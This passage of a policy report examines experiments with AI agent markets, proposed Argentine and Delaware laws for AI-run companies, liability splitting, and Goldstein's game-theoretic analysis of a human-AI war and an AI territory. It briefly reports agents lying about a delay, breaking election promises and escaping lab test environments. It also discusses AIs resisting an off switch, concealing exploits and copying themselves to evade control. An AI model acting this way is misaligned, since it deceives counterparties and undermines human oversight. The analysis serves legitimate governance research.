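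### A market of agents with human owners

Moltbook's agents mostly talked, but in December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long trial in which agents traded on behalf of its staff. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how its model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, then represented each of them, with a $100 budget, in an online marketplace. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language without consulting the employees. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

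Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, though only one led to real exchanges. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

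The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, and they rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even). Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Owners could not make up the difference with better instructions either, since those who told their agents to bargain hard did no better once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices.

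This is the best measurement so far of a problem that came up with Dworkin's auction. Everyone began with $100, but equal budgets did not protect people whose negotiator was weaker. The amounts were small and the traders were volunteer colleagues, so the trial does not measure how large the gap would be among strangers or firms that want to exploit it, where it could easily be larger.

There were other failures. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a dog, made up the excuse that it had replied slowly because it was moving house. The excuse was harmless in that setting, but a counterparty who relied on such a statement in a commercial deal might have a claim against the agent's owner.

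### A market of agents with no owners

In Project Deal, people supplied the goods, budgets and wishes. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether agents would develop economic relations without being told to. They built 24 simulated worlds, each with six identical agents running on a GPT or a DeepSeek model, and ran each world for up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day, plus a little for each call to its model. When its energy ran out, it dropped out permanently. The only new energy came from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could send messages, hold elections and give energy to one another, but nobody told them to trade, share or keep promises.

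In a separate trial world without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but transferred nothing. Across the first twelve worlds with puzzles, they made 86 transfers. Thirty-two of these gave an agent that would have fallen short enough to cover the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients survived the day. Some transfers were loans, which the recipients repaid. But two of the twelve worlds had no transfers, and the trial without puzzles was a single run, so the contrast between worlds with and without puzzles is suggestive at most.

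The twelve worlds also differed in whether winning an election gave an agent real power or only a title. In half of them, the winner decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, the agents held the same elections, but the software assigned the work at random. Real power raised inequality by 0.085 on an index from 0 to 1, partly because winners assigned themselves more work. But it also reduced the number of days with work left unassigned and shortened the longest stretch that any agent went without work.

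Some candidates promised work in return for votes. One offered another agent a puzzle slot, won the election, gave the work to others and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it." Outright breaches like this were rare, but most promises still went unfulfilled. In four worlds where running out of energy had no consequences, agents made 36 promises of work and fulfilled 9. Most of the rest never came due, for instance because the candidate lost. Those worlds had only one transfer, compared with 41 in matched worlds where energy mattered. Agents still competed for work, even though they didn't need the income to keep running.

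None of these economies was healthy. In the first twelve worlds, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units, but the daily charges alone were about two and a half times that. The average agent lasted 11 days. The loans and gifts were therefore between agents that were nearly all running out of energy, and agents in a growing economy might behave quite differently.

Neither Project Deal nor *AI Agent Economics* measured collusion. The closest behavior was trading votes for work, which benefited two agents and harmed the other four, but Zhang and Shang confirmed only eight such trades in the 24 worlds. Karten and colleagues simulated the opposite failure, price wars. These results don't show that agents won't collude, because Zhang and Shang's agents had no customers to overcharge, and Anthropic's agents each represented a different employee in a market that lasted a week.

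### Leaks to the outside

Moltbook was highly permeable, though nobody designed it to be. Agents had sent one another access keys for other companies' services in private messages, so the open database that Wiz found exposed those services too. Jiang and colleagues note that agents on the site can control real cryptocurrency wallets and reach the open internet. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses in the posts and comments, 3,529 of them with a history of transactions. They could not show that the posts caused the transactions, and in several cases they checked, the transactions came first. The clearest financial effect came from what people believed about the agents. According to Li, one joke cryptocurrency rose 1,800% on the idea that the machines had become sentient.

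Unlike Moltbook, the leading laboratories try to contain their agents, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other systems.

These escapes matter more for sandbox design than anything on Moltbook, because the companies involved had strong reasons to keep the barrier intact. A sandbox economy would be harder to seal than a test environment because it has to stay partly open.

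### Agents with nothing of their own

Most of this evidence concerns accidents. The agents on Moltbook and in Project Deal acted for people and owned nothing they could lose. Zerhoudi and colleagues add that Moltbook's agents had no memory between sessions. Such an agent has no reason to defend a separate domain or resent an operator who closes it, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system with such reasons would behave.

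Zhang and Shang came closest to giving agents a stake, because an agent that ran out of energy was out for good. In four further worlds they removed the instruction to survive, and agents rescued one another about as often as before. This might mean that the agents valued staying in the game without being told to, or that models trained on human writing fall into familiar habits of lending and helping. Humans only set the rules and charges from outside, and the agents could not bargain with them or resist. An experiment on peace between humans and AIs would have to give AIs something that people could take away, and give people a reason to take it.

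## What separate legal forms and zones have governments proposed?

In 2026 Argentina and Delaware, the US state where most American companies incorporate, drafted laws that would let AI agents run companies. The company would be the legal person, not the agent. But a company can own property and pay damages, which no agent on Moltbook or in Project Deal could do.

### Argentina's automated companies

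Argentine law currently requires a company's members to be humans or legal persons that humans represent, as El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains. In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the general companies law of 1972. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that the bill would create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. It could sign contracts and hold assets, and would not need human shareholders. Its most autonomous version follows the model of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which runs on rules coded into blockchain software.

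Because this is a general company law, founders would not have to apply to join a trial, and the new form would remain available unless Congress amended the law to remove it.

The bill still relies on people in several roles, which one legal analysis calls its "human floor". A human representative has to sign anything that legally needs a person's signature. The human promoter who sets up the company has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The company also needs a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. Directors who set up or oversee an AI system are still liable for its actions.

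This floor of liability has gaps. The promoter's liability concerns obligations at formation, so it may not cover a loss that the agents cause two years later. In *Algocracia y DAO*, the lawyer Carlos Alberto Fossaceca lists the grounds for holding a DAO's administrator liable: wilful misconduct, abuse of powers, and breaking the law, the statutes or proper instructions. An administrator who did none of these things would have a defence, even if the software had caused someone severe losses. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) calls this the most delicate legal point in the bill, because courts would have to attribute intent and weigh proof in a business without human operators.

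Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, told senators on 24 June that there was no reason to expect such companies to be less safe, as Ybarra reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). The second hearing, due the following week, was delayed until 11 August and is summarised in Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*. Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer, said the bill's only use was to limit business owners' liability. The head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit replied that the bill left money-laundering controls intact. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, warned that founders were leaving because the laws of places like Delaware suited them better.

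Nine days later, the government gave way on the central point. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person, which rules out a company with no human involvement. It is less clear whether that person must be human, because Bullrich spoke of "responsables físicos", meaning humans, but then described a rule that would accept a legal person with the expertise to control the automated systems. That legal person could be another company, whose owners have limited liability of their own.

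The bill also met resistance from the provinces. The Senado de la Provincia de Corrientes objects in *Resolución Nº 14* that several articles could intrude on provincial powers. A rival text in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies but includes human responsibility in its title. Ybarra reported in *Patricia Bullrich encuentra obstáculos en el Senado para impulsar las iniciativas* (2026) that by 1 September Bullrich was facing obstacles to the government's initiatives in general. In December, Markovic's *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026) still described the non-human corporation as a proposal.

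### Delaware's AI-run company

Delaware's plan is narrower and far more closely supervised. It uses a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the authorities suspend some rules for selected firms. Unlike participants in a sandbox economy, these firms deal with ordinary businesses and not only with other agents.

The plan came from state officials and a company with an interest in it. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee was working on a sandbox and that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had formed a separate group to study its structure. A draft bill dated 2 June 2026 followed. In July, Patibanda-Sanchez presented the plan in Fortune with John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software and leads the partnership developing the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal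 identity* points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme that Nay's firm is building.

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Each AIC would have a single owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. Only organisations formed under Delaware law could apply, since the sandbox's definition of an entity leaves out individuals. An AIC could test its business only with counterparties, which must meet the same definition. Read literally, this means an AIC could sell to other organisations but not to consumers.

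Each applicant lists the state laws, regulations and licences it wants to be exempt from. A committee decides which ones to suspend, but any agency that enforces a rule can block its suspension. Criminal and consumer protection laws still apply, and an AIC may not be a bank.

An AIC that causes harm owes the damages itself. Its member is also liable if the member used it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft also makes the agent's state of mind easier to prove by having courts presume that the agent knew anything it could derive from its training and intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions.

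The member's protection also depends on the AIC having adequate capital. An AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets. If they don't, the member has to add money, and a creditor can enforce that duty. So if an AIC with $500,000 loses a lawsuit and owes $5 million, the member appears to have to contribute the missing $4.5 million, plus the minimum. This seems to contradict another section, which frees the member from the AIC's debts, including "by way of contribution". If the duty to contribute prevails, the member has little protection and victims can recover much more, though no more than the member can pay. The member may itself be a small company with limited liability.

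Delaware could close its sandbox quickly. Each test must finish within 24 months, the programme ends after 30 months, and the law expires 36 months after enactment. Applicants must swear that they can terminate their agent. The sandbox's administrator can order an AIC dissolved on reasonable grounds, which include harm to the state's interests, and members can dissolve their own AICs at any time.

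The Secretary of State would hold much of this power. She or her designee would be the administrator, and she would chair the committee and appoint two of its ten voting members. A participant could appeal the administrator's decision to the committee, but the draft allows no further appeal. Making the committee's decision final is useful in an emergency, but it would leave an applicant rejected for bad reasons with little recourse.

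All of this helps contain accidents. It offers nothing to an AI with goals of its own, because the member collects the profits, can retrain the agent and can shut the company down. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, but under the June draft only the member can bring a case in the company's name.

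The draft has no sponsor or bill number, and it needs a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax and fees. Markovic reports that it has cleared a legislative subcommittee.

### State bans on AI personhood

Other US states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. Markovic counts at least four states with such bans.

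These bans may have little effect on AI-run companies, because the legal person in Delaware's draft is a company, and every state recognises companies. It is also unclear whether an AI could form a limited liability company (LLC), a common type of small business, under existing law. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) recounts legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that US law does not explicitly require a human to form one. But Patibanda-Sanchez said an AI probably could not start an LLC in Delaware because of the "human touches" in the process, according to GovTech.

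### Robot zones, regulatory sandboxes and data embassies

Some governments have changed the rules for particular places or trials without creating a new kind of company. In 2003, Japan approved a special zone in Fukuoka Prefecture where developers could test robots on public roads. The authorities eased the traffic rules that had kept robots off the street, and the companies and universities running the tests remained responsible for their machines. Officials gave permission for specific tests, so they could end a test without closing the zone. The zone was a step towards nationwide rules for small delivery robots, which Japan has allowed on its streets since an amendment to its traffic law took effect in April 2023.

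The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Under Article 57, a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines for breaches of the Act, but it remains liable for damage to third parties. The authority can suspend testing if it finds a significant risk that cannot be mitigated.

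Extraterritoriality puts people or assets in one country under another authority's law. A data embassy does this for a set of computers. In 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg agreed that Estonia could keep copies of critical government databases in a Luxembourg data centre, with protections like those of an embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not enter that part of the building without Estonia's consent. Only the Estonian state may use the data embassy, and these protections last as long as the agreement.

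Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, would extend the idea to commercial computing through three types of hub. In the first, a foreign government could run a data centre in Saudi Arabia under its own law. In the second, a private operator could host one under a foreign government's law. In the third, the virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider could keep customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, whose courts could issue orders about the data. The first two types would rest on agreements between governments, so Saudi Arabia could close such a hub by ending the agreement, though this would do some damage to its reputation as a host.

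Semafor's *A radical idea to make the UAE an AI innovation hub* (2024) reports that investors have suggested a Gulf zone without copyright, where companies could train models without facing lawsuits from publishers and musicians. There was no sign that any government would adopt the idea.

None of these places gives an AI any rights. They exempt human firms from certain rules or protect a state's data, and the AI systems inside them remain somebody's property. The host country's police couldn't reach an agent on a server in a data embassy, but the agent's owner could still delete it. The practical danger is that a human owner could use such a place to keep evidence or assets away from a court, which is also the main worry about AI-run companies.

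### Many companies, little money

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they put into it. Legislators accept this for businesses run by people because it encourages investment. Owners of AI-run companies could exploit it far more cheaply.

A firm with $20 million runs 200 chemical depots, and an AI agent manages each one. A spill at one depot does $10 million of damage, and the firm can compensate the victims in full. If the owner had instead put each depot into its own company with $100,000, the victims would recover only 1% of their loss from the company responsible. The other 199 companies would keep their money because they did nothing wrong.

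Splitting also gives the owner less reason to take care. Suppose a better sensor costs $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of the spill from 10% to 5%. It would prevent an average of $500,000 of damage a year, so a single firm liable for the damage would buy it. An owner who can lose only $100,000 would save an average of $5,000 a year, so would not buy it.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so a capital requirement for each entity becomes ineffective once owners can create many of them. Requiring larger entities would help little. If the law made every company hold at least five depots, the victims of the spill would recover $500,000, or 5%.

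Zucca also argues that many entities will run on the same model, so one defect could make them all fail together. Suppose an update makes all 200 agents open the wrong valve on the same day, and each causes $1 million of damage. The damage totals $200 million, but the companies have only $20 million combined, so the victims recover 10% whether or not the owner split the business.

Insurance does not easily solve this. Suppose 200 depots each have a 1% chance of a $1 million accident each year. If accidents are independent, an insurer can expect two a year and charge each company about $10,000. If every accident comes from a shared defect, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $200 million in the remaining year. The average cost is the same, but the premiums bring in only $2 million a year, so the insurer would need a huge reserve from the start.

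Zucca concludes that it matters most to give the model's developer an incentive to take care. Under current law, the developer bears only a small part of the harm caused by defects in its model. To take enough care, it would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. That would be $180 million in the example. Zucca compares this with securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells them to investors. Securitisation rules require the bank to keep at least 5% of the risk, which would be $9 million in the example.

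Capital rules can also fail to reward efforts to make rare shared failures rarer. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5% standard, under which an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure expected once in 500 years may fall outside that calculation. An insurer or developer that made it ten times rarer would then get no reduction in the capital it must hold.

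Delaware's draft would block some of this. An AIC may not own another AIC, and the committee must approve each innovation separately, so nobody could register 200 companies in an afternoon. The limit on registrations comes from the trial's small size, and a permanent law that let anyone register an AIC online would remove it.

### Which AI caused the harm?

A victim also has to find out whom to sue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a man in 2030 who lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

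Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, so that a court can hold the right person responsible. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another as units with stable goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs both, because agents will make many decisions that no human sees, and penalizing the owner will not always change what an agent does. Penalizing the agent might change its behavior, but only if the penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

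One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. An AI can sign contracts or sell assets for the company by presenting its digital certificate, and anything done without the certificate does not legally count as the company's act. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass on limited permissions to other agents. Since every A-corp must have identifiable owners, every certified action can be traced to a person.

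Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and the A-corp holds both. An AI that controlled an A-corp would be foolish to share the certificate with an AI that had different goals, because that AI might spend the assets on those goals. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect each A-corp to end up controlled by AIs with the same goals, which would respond to a fine much as a person does.

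The argument for thin identity is strong, at least for actions that carry a certificate. But the victims in the network example would have learned nothing from it unless the law also required agents to use certificates, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough. The argument for thick identity is more speculative because it depends on agents having lasting goals and needing the company's assets to pursue them. A fine would be less of a threat to a system that could hide money elsewhere or borrow computing power from its owner.

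### Companies that copy themselves

Before today's agents existed, *Human Indignity* (2018) warned that companies might exploit copying. It described a "suicidal corporation", which another company creates to carry out an illegal goal and which then ceases to exist so that its creator escapes responsibility.

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, have developed the idea in a paper on what they call machine corporations. In their main scenario, as Markovic describes it, thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises DAOs, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and sets up new ones to receive them.

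Hoel and Aguirre also argue that such a company would have an unfair advantage over human-run rivals. It would break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine, while a human manager also has to consider prison. Prosecutors would struggle to prove what it intended, since the evidence might be in reasoning logs of millions or billions of documents.

The scenario is a forecast, and some of it depends on choices that governments have yet to make. Delaware's presumption that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions would spare prosecutors much of the search through logs. A human owner who directed the scheme could also still face prison. That threat disappears only when nobody knew of the crime, or when prosecutors cannot reach the person who did. The movement of assets is a more plausible part of the forecast, because human fraudsters already use shell companies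 to do this and software would do it faster.

Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require every company to have a named person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. They also propose a national register of agents, a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read, and stricter anti-money-laundering standards that could cut companies off from banks. They say they do not know how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human, or how far one state can restrict companies formed in another.

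### Who would pay?

Supporters of a registered entity reply that it gives victims somebody to sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez call it "a defined target" for responsibility and damages, and they warn that a ban would push the activity offshore, onto infrastructure that no court can reach. Milei made a similar case to critics such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The two also disagreed over a comparison to the Dutch East India Company.

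They are right that registration helps. An AIC would have to name its member, keep records and maintain a registered agent in Delaware to receive legal papers, so a business that lost money to one would know where to file a claim. But *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) points out that making the machine pay is "an empty formality" if it owns nothing. The requirements would also apply only to companies that register. Those in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario would stay in the Marshall Islands, because even a well-run sandbox in Delaware would give them no reason to move.

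Brensing proposes that AI systems run operating companies, each with a fixed purpose, under a human-controlled holding company that would own the companies and bear ultimate liability. Humans could reverse the arrangement if it went wrong. A pilot with limited companies in the European Union is in development and has no results yet.

For the chemical depots, a liable holding company would undo the effect of splitting. One of Zucca's recommendations, adding up liability across all entities under common control, would have the same result. Neither measure would create more money, as the second column of figures shows.

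| Arrangement | Paid after one $10 million spill | Paid after a shared fault costing $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with $20 million | $10 million (100%) | $20 million (10%) |
| 200 companies with $100,000 each | $100,000 (1%) | $20 million (10%) |
| 200 companies under a liable holding company, $20 million in total | $10 million (100%) | $20 million (10%) |
| The same group, with a developer that covers the shortfall | $10 million (100%) | $200 million (100%) |

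The last row assumes that the developer has $180 million available, which is why Zucca would also require developers to hold capital against defects in their models. A large laboratory could probably pay that much, but a small developer that gives its model away might not be able to. A fault in a model that thousands of firms use could also cost far more than $200 million.

A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm on its own. Air Canada tried this argument with its chatbot. The law would not by itself make a parent company pay an AIC's debts, because the parent's defence would be that the AIC is a separate legal person.

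## Why might humans and AIs fight, and would a territory for AIs help?

The company laws proposed in Argentina and Delaware do little to prevent conflict with AIs that have their own goals. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies to this problem a theory political scientists use to explain wars between states. One remedy the paper suggests is a territory for AIs.

Goldstein considers AIs that have goals in conflict with human goals, can plan around what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Much weaker AIs would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain, just as people don't bargain with ants. The AIs Goldstein considers could fight without a government by rebelling inside existing countries, and most wars today are civil wars. But Goldstein also describes how they might form a government, starting with strikes at the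 companies that employ them, then pooling money for shared projects, voting online, setting up police forces to protect one another, and finally collecting taxes.

Totschnig (2023) had already argued in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that writers on AI risk were neglecting one motive for violence: an AI might come to see humans as a threat to its existence. Goldstein asks whether a conflict of interests would lead to war at all, since most conflicts don't.

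### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon imagines two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to find such a split.

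*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a version that is easier to apply to AIs. Two parties, A and B, dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the war destroys a share d of the value. The winner takes the remaining 1 − d. A therefore expects p(1 − d) from war, and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d).

Now suppose they consider a peaceful deal that gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers the deal to war if x is more than p(1 − d). B prefers it if 1 − x is more than (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the same as x being less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Both prefer peace whenever

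p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one leaves d, so the range of possible deals is exactly as wide as the share that war would destroy. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, and A's share can be anything between 0.4 and 0.6. (Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is B's payoff from war. In this example it would also be 0.4, which would leave no range at all.)

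The model does not guarantee a fair deal. If A's chance of winning is only 0.3, the range falls to 0.24 to 0.44, so the weaker side still prefers peace to fighting but gets worse terms.

Powell calls a party dissatisfied if it expects more from war than it has now. AIs own nothing at present, so any expected gain from war would make them dissatisfied. If the total at stake is 1, a group of AIs with a 10% chance of winning would expect 0.08 from a war that destroyed a fifth of it, and humans would expect 0.72. If humans handed over 0.08 instead, they would keep 0.92, which is 0.2 more than they would expect from war, because nothing would be destroyed. This is the basic case for giving AIs something to lose, such as land or rights to own property and trade.

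The argument uses Fearon's assumptions that there is a true probability that one side would win, that neither side likes all-or-nothing gambles, and that the parties can divide whatever they are fighting over. Nobody knows how a future AI would treat risk, but Powell shows that when war is destructive, a deal is possible even between parties that like to gamble.

Division is a harder problem. Goldstein expects disputes over whether humans may keep an off switch, and it isn't obvious how the two sides could divide one. Fearon argues that parties can usually make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues. For example, humans might pay an AI to accept the switch, but the AI would then have to trust them not to use it and take the money back. This fits Powell's view that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems, in which there is a deal both sides prefer to war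 but neither can be sure the other will keep it.

### Disagreement about who would win

A deal can also fail because the two sides disagree about p. Suppose humans think they have a 70% chance of winning, the AIs think they have a 60% chance, and war would destroy a fifth of the total (d = 0.2). Humans will then demand at least 0.56 of the total and the AIs at least 0.48, which adds up to 1.04, more than is available. If the AIs had put their chance at 50%, they would have accepted 0.40, and a deal would have been possible. At this value of d, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 125%.

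Goldstein thinks disagreement on this scale is unusually likely between humans and AIs. Scores on AI tests do not translate into chances of winning a war. No such war has happened, and much of one might be fought over computer networks, where there is little history to learn from. A weapon that is deadly to one side could be useless against the other. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and their makers can't explain how they reach their decisions. Measuring AI abilities has become harder since Goldstein wrote, because the best agents now exceed what METR's tests can measure.

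All this makes the odds uncertain. Two uncertain parties could still agree, but Goldstein gives three reasons why humans and AIs might not. They may analyse the same evidence differently. Many people assume that AIs will always be obedient tools, so they would put the human chance of winning at 100% and see nothing to negotiate. Each side would also have a reason to bluff.

Fearon considers bluffing the most important factor because without it, the parties could tell each other how strong they are. Suppose an AI knows of a software flaw that would let it shut down a country's power grid. It could prove this by describing the flaw, but engineers would then fix it and the AI would lose its advantage. If it keeps the flaw secret, humans have no reason to believe its threat to shut down the grid. Honest communication therefore puts the AI at a disadvantage even when both sides would prefer a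 deal.

Goldstein's remedies are better tests of military abilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. They would probably help, but Powell gives reason to think that better information won't always prevent or end a war. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in 1939, the British government became more certain what kind of opponent it had and more willing to fight. Some civil wars continue for years after both sides have learned each other's strength. More accurate tests could show humans that they face an AI whose demands they would rather fight than meet.

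### Power shifts

Even perfect information would not solve the commitment problem. Goldstein expects AIs to grow more powerful, perhaps in sudden jumps, as developers use more computing power and AIs help improve other AIs. If humans agreed to a deal today, they would know that the AIs could demand better terms later. A two-round version of the bargaining model shows how this can lead the side losing power to attack early. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and how far AIs may improve other AIs.

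### Why a limited war needs symmetry

The last of Goldstein's three causes, missing focal points, affects how far a war spreads more than how it starts. Both sides would be better off if they fought only over limited aims, with limited weapons, but neither wants to hold back alone. Goldstein models this as a "stag hunt", a game in which cooperation is best for everyone but risky because the other player might not cooperate. In the table, the first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AIs'.

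| | AIs fight a total war | AIs fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humans fight a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If humans expect the AIs to wage total war, humans get a payoff of 0.1 by doing the same and nothing by holding back. If they expect the AIs to hold back, they get 0.4 by also holding back and only 0.3 by escalating. The AIs face the same payoffs. Both total war and limited war are therefore stable outcomes, and expectations determine which one occurs. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

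The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people form such expectations without talking to each other. If several people each name a positive number, and win a prize only if they all name the same one, they tend to choose 1. The number 1 is a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. Schelling thought limits in war work the same way. A coastline is a good stopping place because nobody can cross the water by accident, whereas an army that stops in the middle of a field can easily advance another hundred metres. The distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons is equally clear.

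A limit is also more likely to hold if both sides can break it, because each then has something to lose. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, proposed aiming at an enemy's military forces and sparing its people, to give the enemy a strong reason to spare American cities. That reasoning fails if AIs have no cities, or anything comparable, for humans to spare in return. There may be no AI civilians, because any AI might be able to fight. AIs may also have no farmland to burn and no prisoners to exchange, and biological weapons don't affect software.

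Today's leading models could probably recognise the same stopping places that people do, because they learn from human writing, including writing about coastlines, the Geneva Conventions and Schelling. Goldstein may therefore exaggerate this part of the problem. But an AI that recognised a ban on attacking civilians would still gain little from obeying it if it had no civilians of its own.

Several of Goldstein's suggestions would create symmetry without giving AIs territory. Designers could build AIs that resemble humans, give them bodies, or keep military AIs clearly separate from civilian ones. Humans could also borrow an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard and publish a "price list" that matched each human city to a computer cluster, which humans would destroy if AIs attacked the city.

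### Goldstein's AI state

Goldstein thinks geography may be one of the greatest obstacles to finding focal points. To address this, he suggests that humans voluntarily create a physical state for AIs, for example in Antarctica. Each side would then control distinct resources, with a visible line between them. If war came, the two sides could fight over that line without trying to destroy each other everywhere.

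Goldstein also suggests that AIs should live under democratic government. Many political scientists believe that democracies almost never go to war with one another, an idea known as the democratic peace. Existing democracies could admit AIs as citizens, or humans could help build a new democratic state for AIs alone. He leaves open what institutions such a state would have.

Voting would be difficult to arrange. If every AI had one vote, a faction could win elections by copying itself, just as Ben could win more computing time by registering a second agent. If all the copies shared a single vote, somebody would have to decide when a copy had changed enough to count as a separate citizen. The democratic peace also might not extend to AIs. Voters in human democracies may oppose wars partly because they or their children could die in them, and an AI with a backup copy would have less reason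 to fear dying.

An AI state is also in tension with some of Goldstein's other proposals. To make it harder for AIs to organise against humans, he suggests building them with many different designs and giving them rights and a national identity within existing countries. They would then be loyal to those countries and not to a government of their own, which is what an AI state would give them. Humans could pursue both policies with different groups of AIs, but not with the same group.

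A border clearly addresses only one of the three causes of war, the lack of focal points. It would give both sides an easily recognised line, and crossing it would be an obvious sign that the peace had ended.

A border could increase or reduce disagreement about who would win, depending on whether human inspectors could cross it. If they could visit every data centre, they could count the chips and estimate what the AIs could do. If the territory were closed, humans would have to guess, and might know less than they do now, when human companies own the machines.

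A border would not stop power shifts, and it could make them worse. Goldstein cites the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel captured in 1967. Whoever held it gained a military advantage, so no way of sharing it was stable. A territory with plentiful computing power would pose the same problem, because AIs could use that power to improve themselves and then demand more. Humans might reasonably refuse to grant a territory large enough to satisfy the AIs, even if both sides would have been content with the border at first.

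### What would be behind the border?

A territory works as a focal point only if the things each side values are on its own side of the border. Goldstein points out that data centres may stand inside human cities, so an attack on the AIs could kill many people. The AIs would have to move their computers into their own territory before the border could work as a focal point. Even then, distance would protect the two sides unequally. Armies get weaker as they move away from home, which helps to keep distant countries at peace, but a cyberattack launched from Antarctica would be as strong as one launched from nearby.

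AIs can also leave a territory by copying themselves to computers elsewhere. Suppose AIs run their state from 40 data centres in Antarctica, and each AI keeps a backup on a rented server in Frankfurt. If humans destroyed all 40 sites, the AIs would lose their hardware but could start again from the backups. Threatening the sites would therefore be less effective than threatening a human city, whose inhabitants have no copies.

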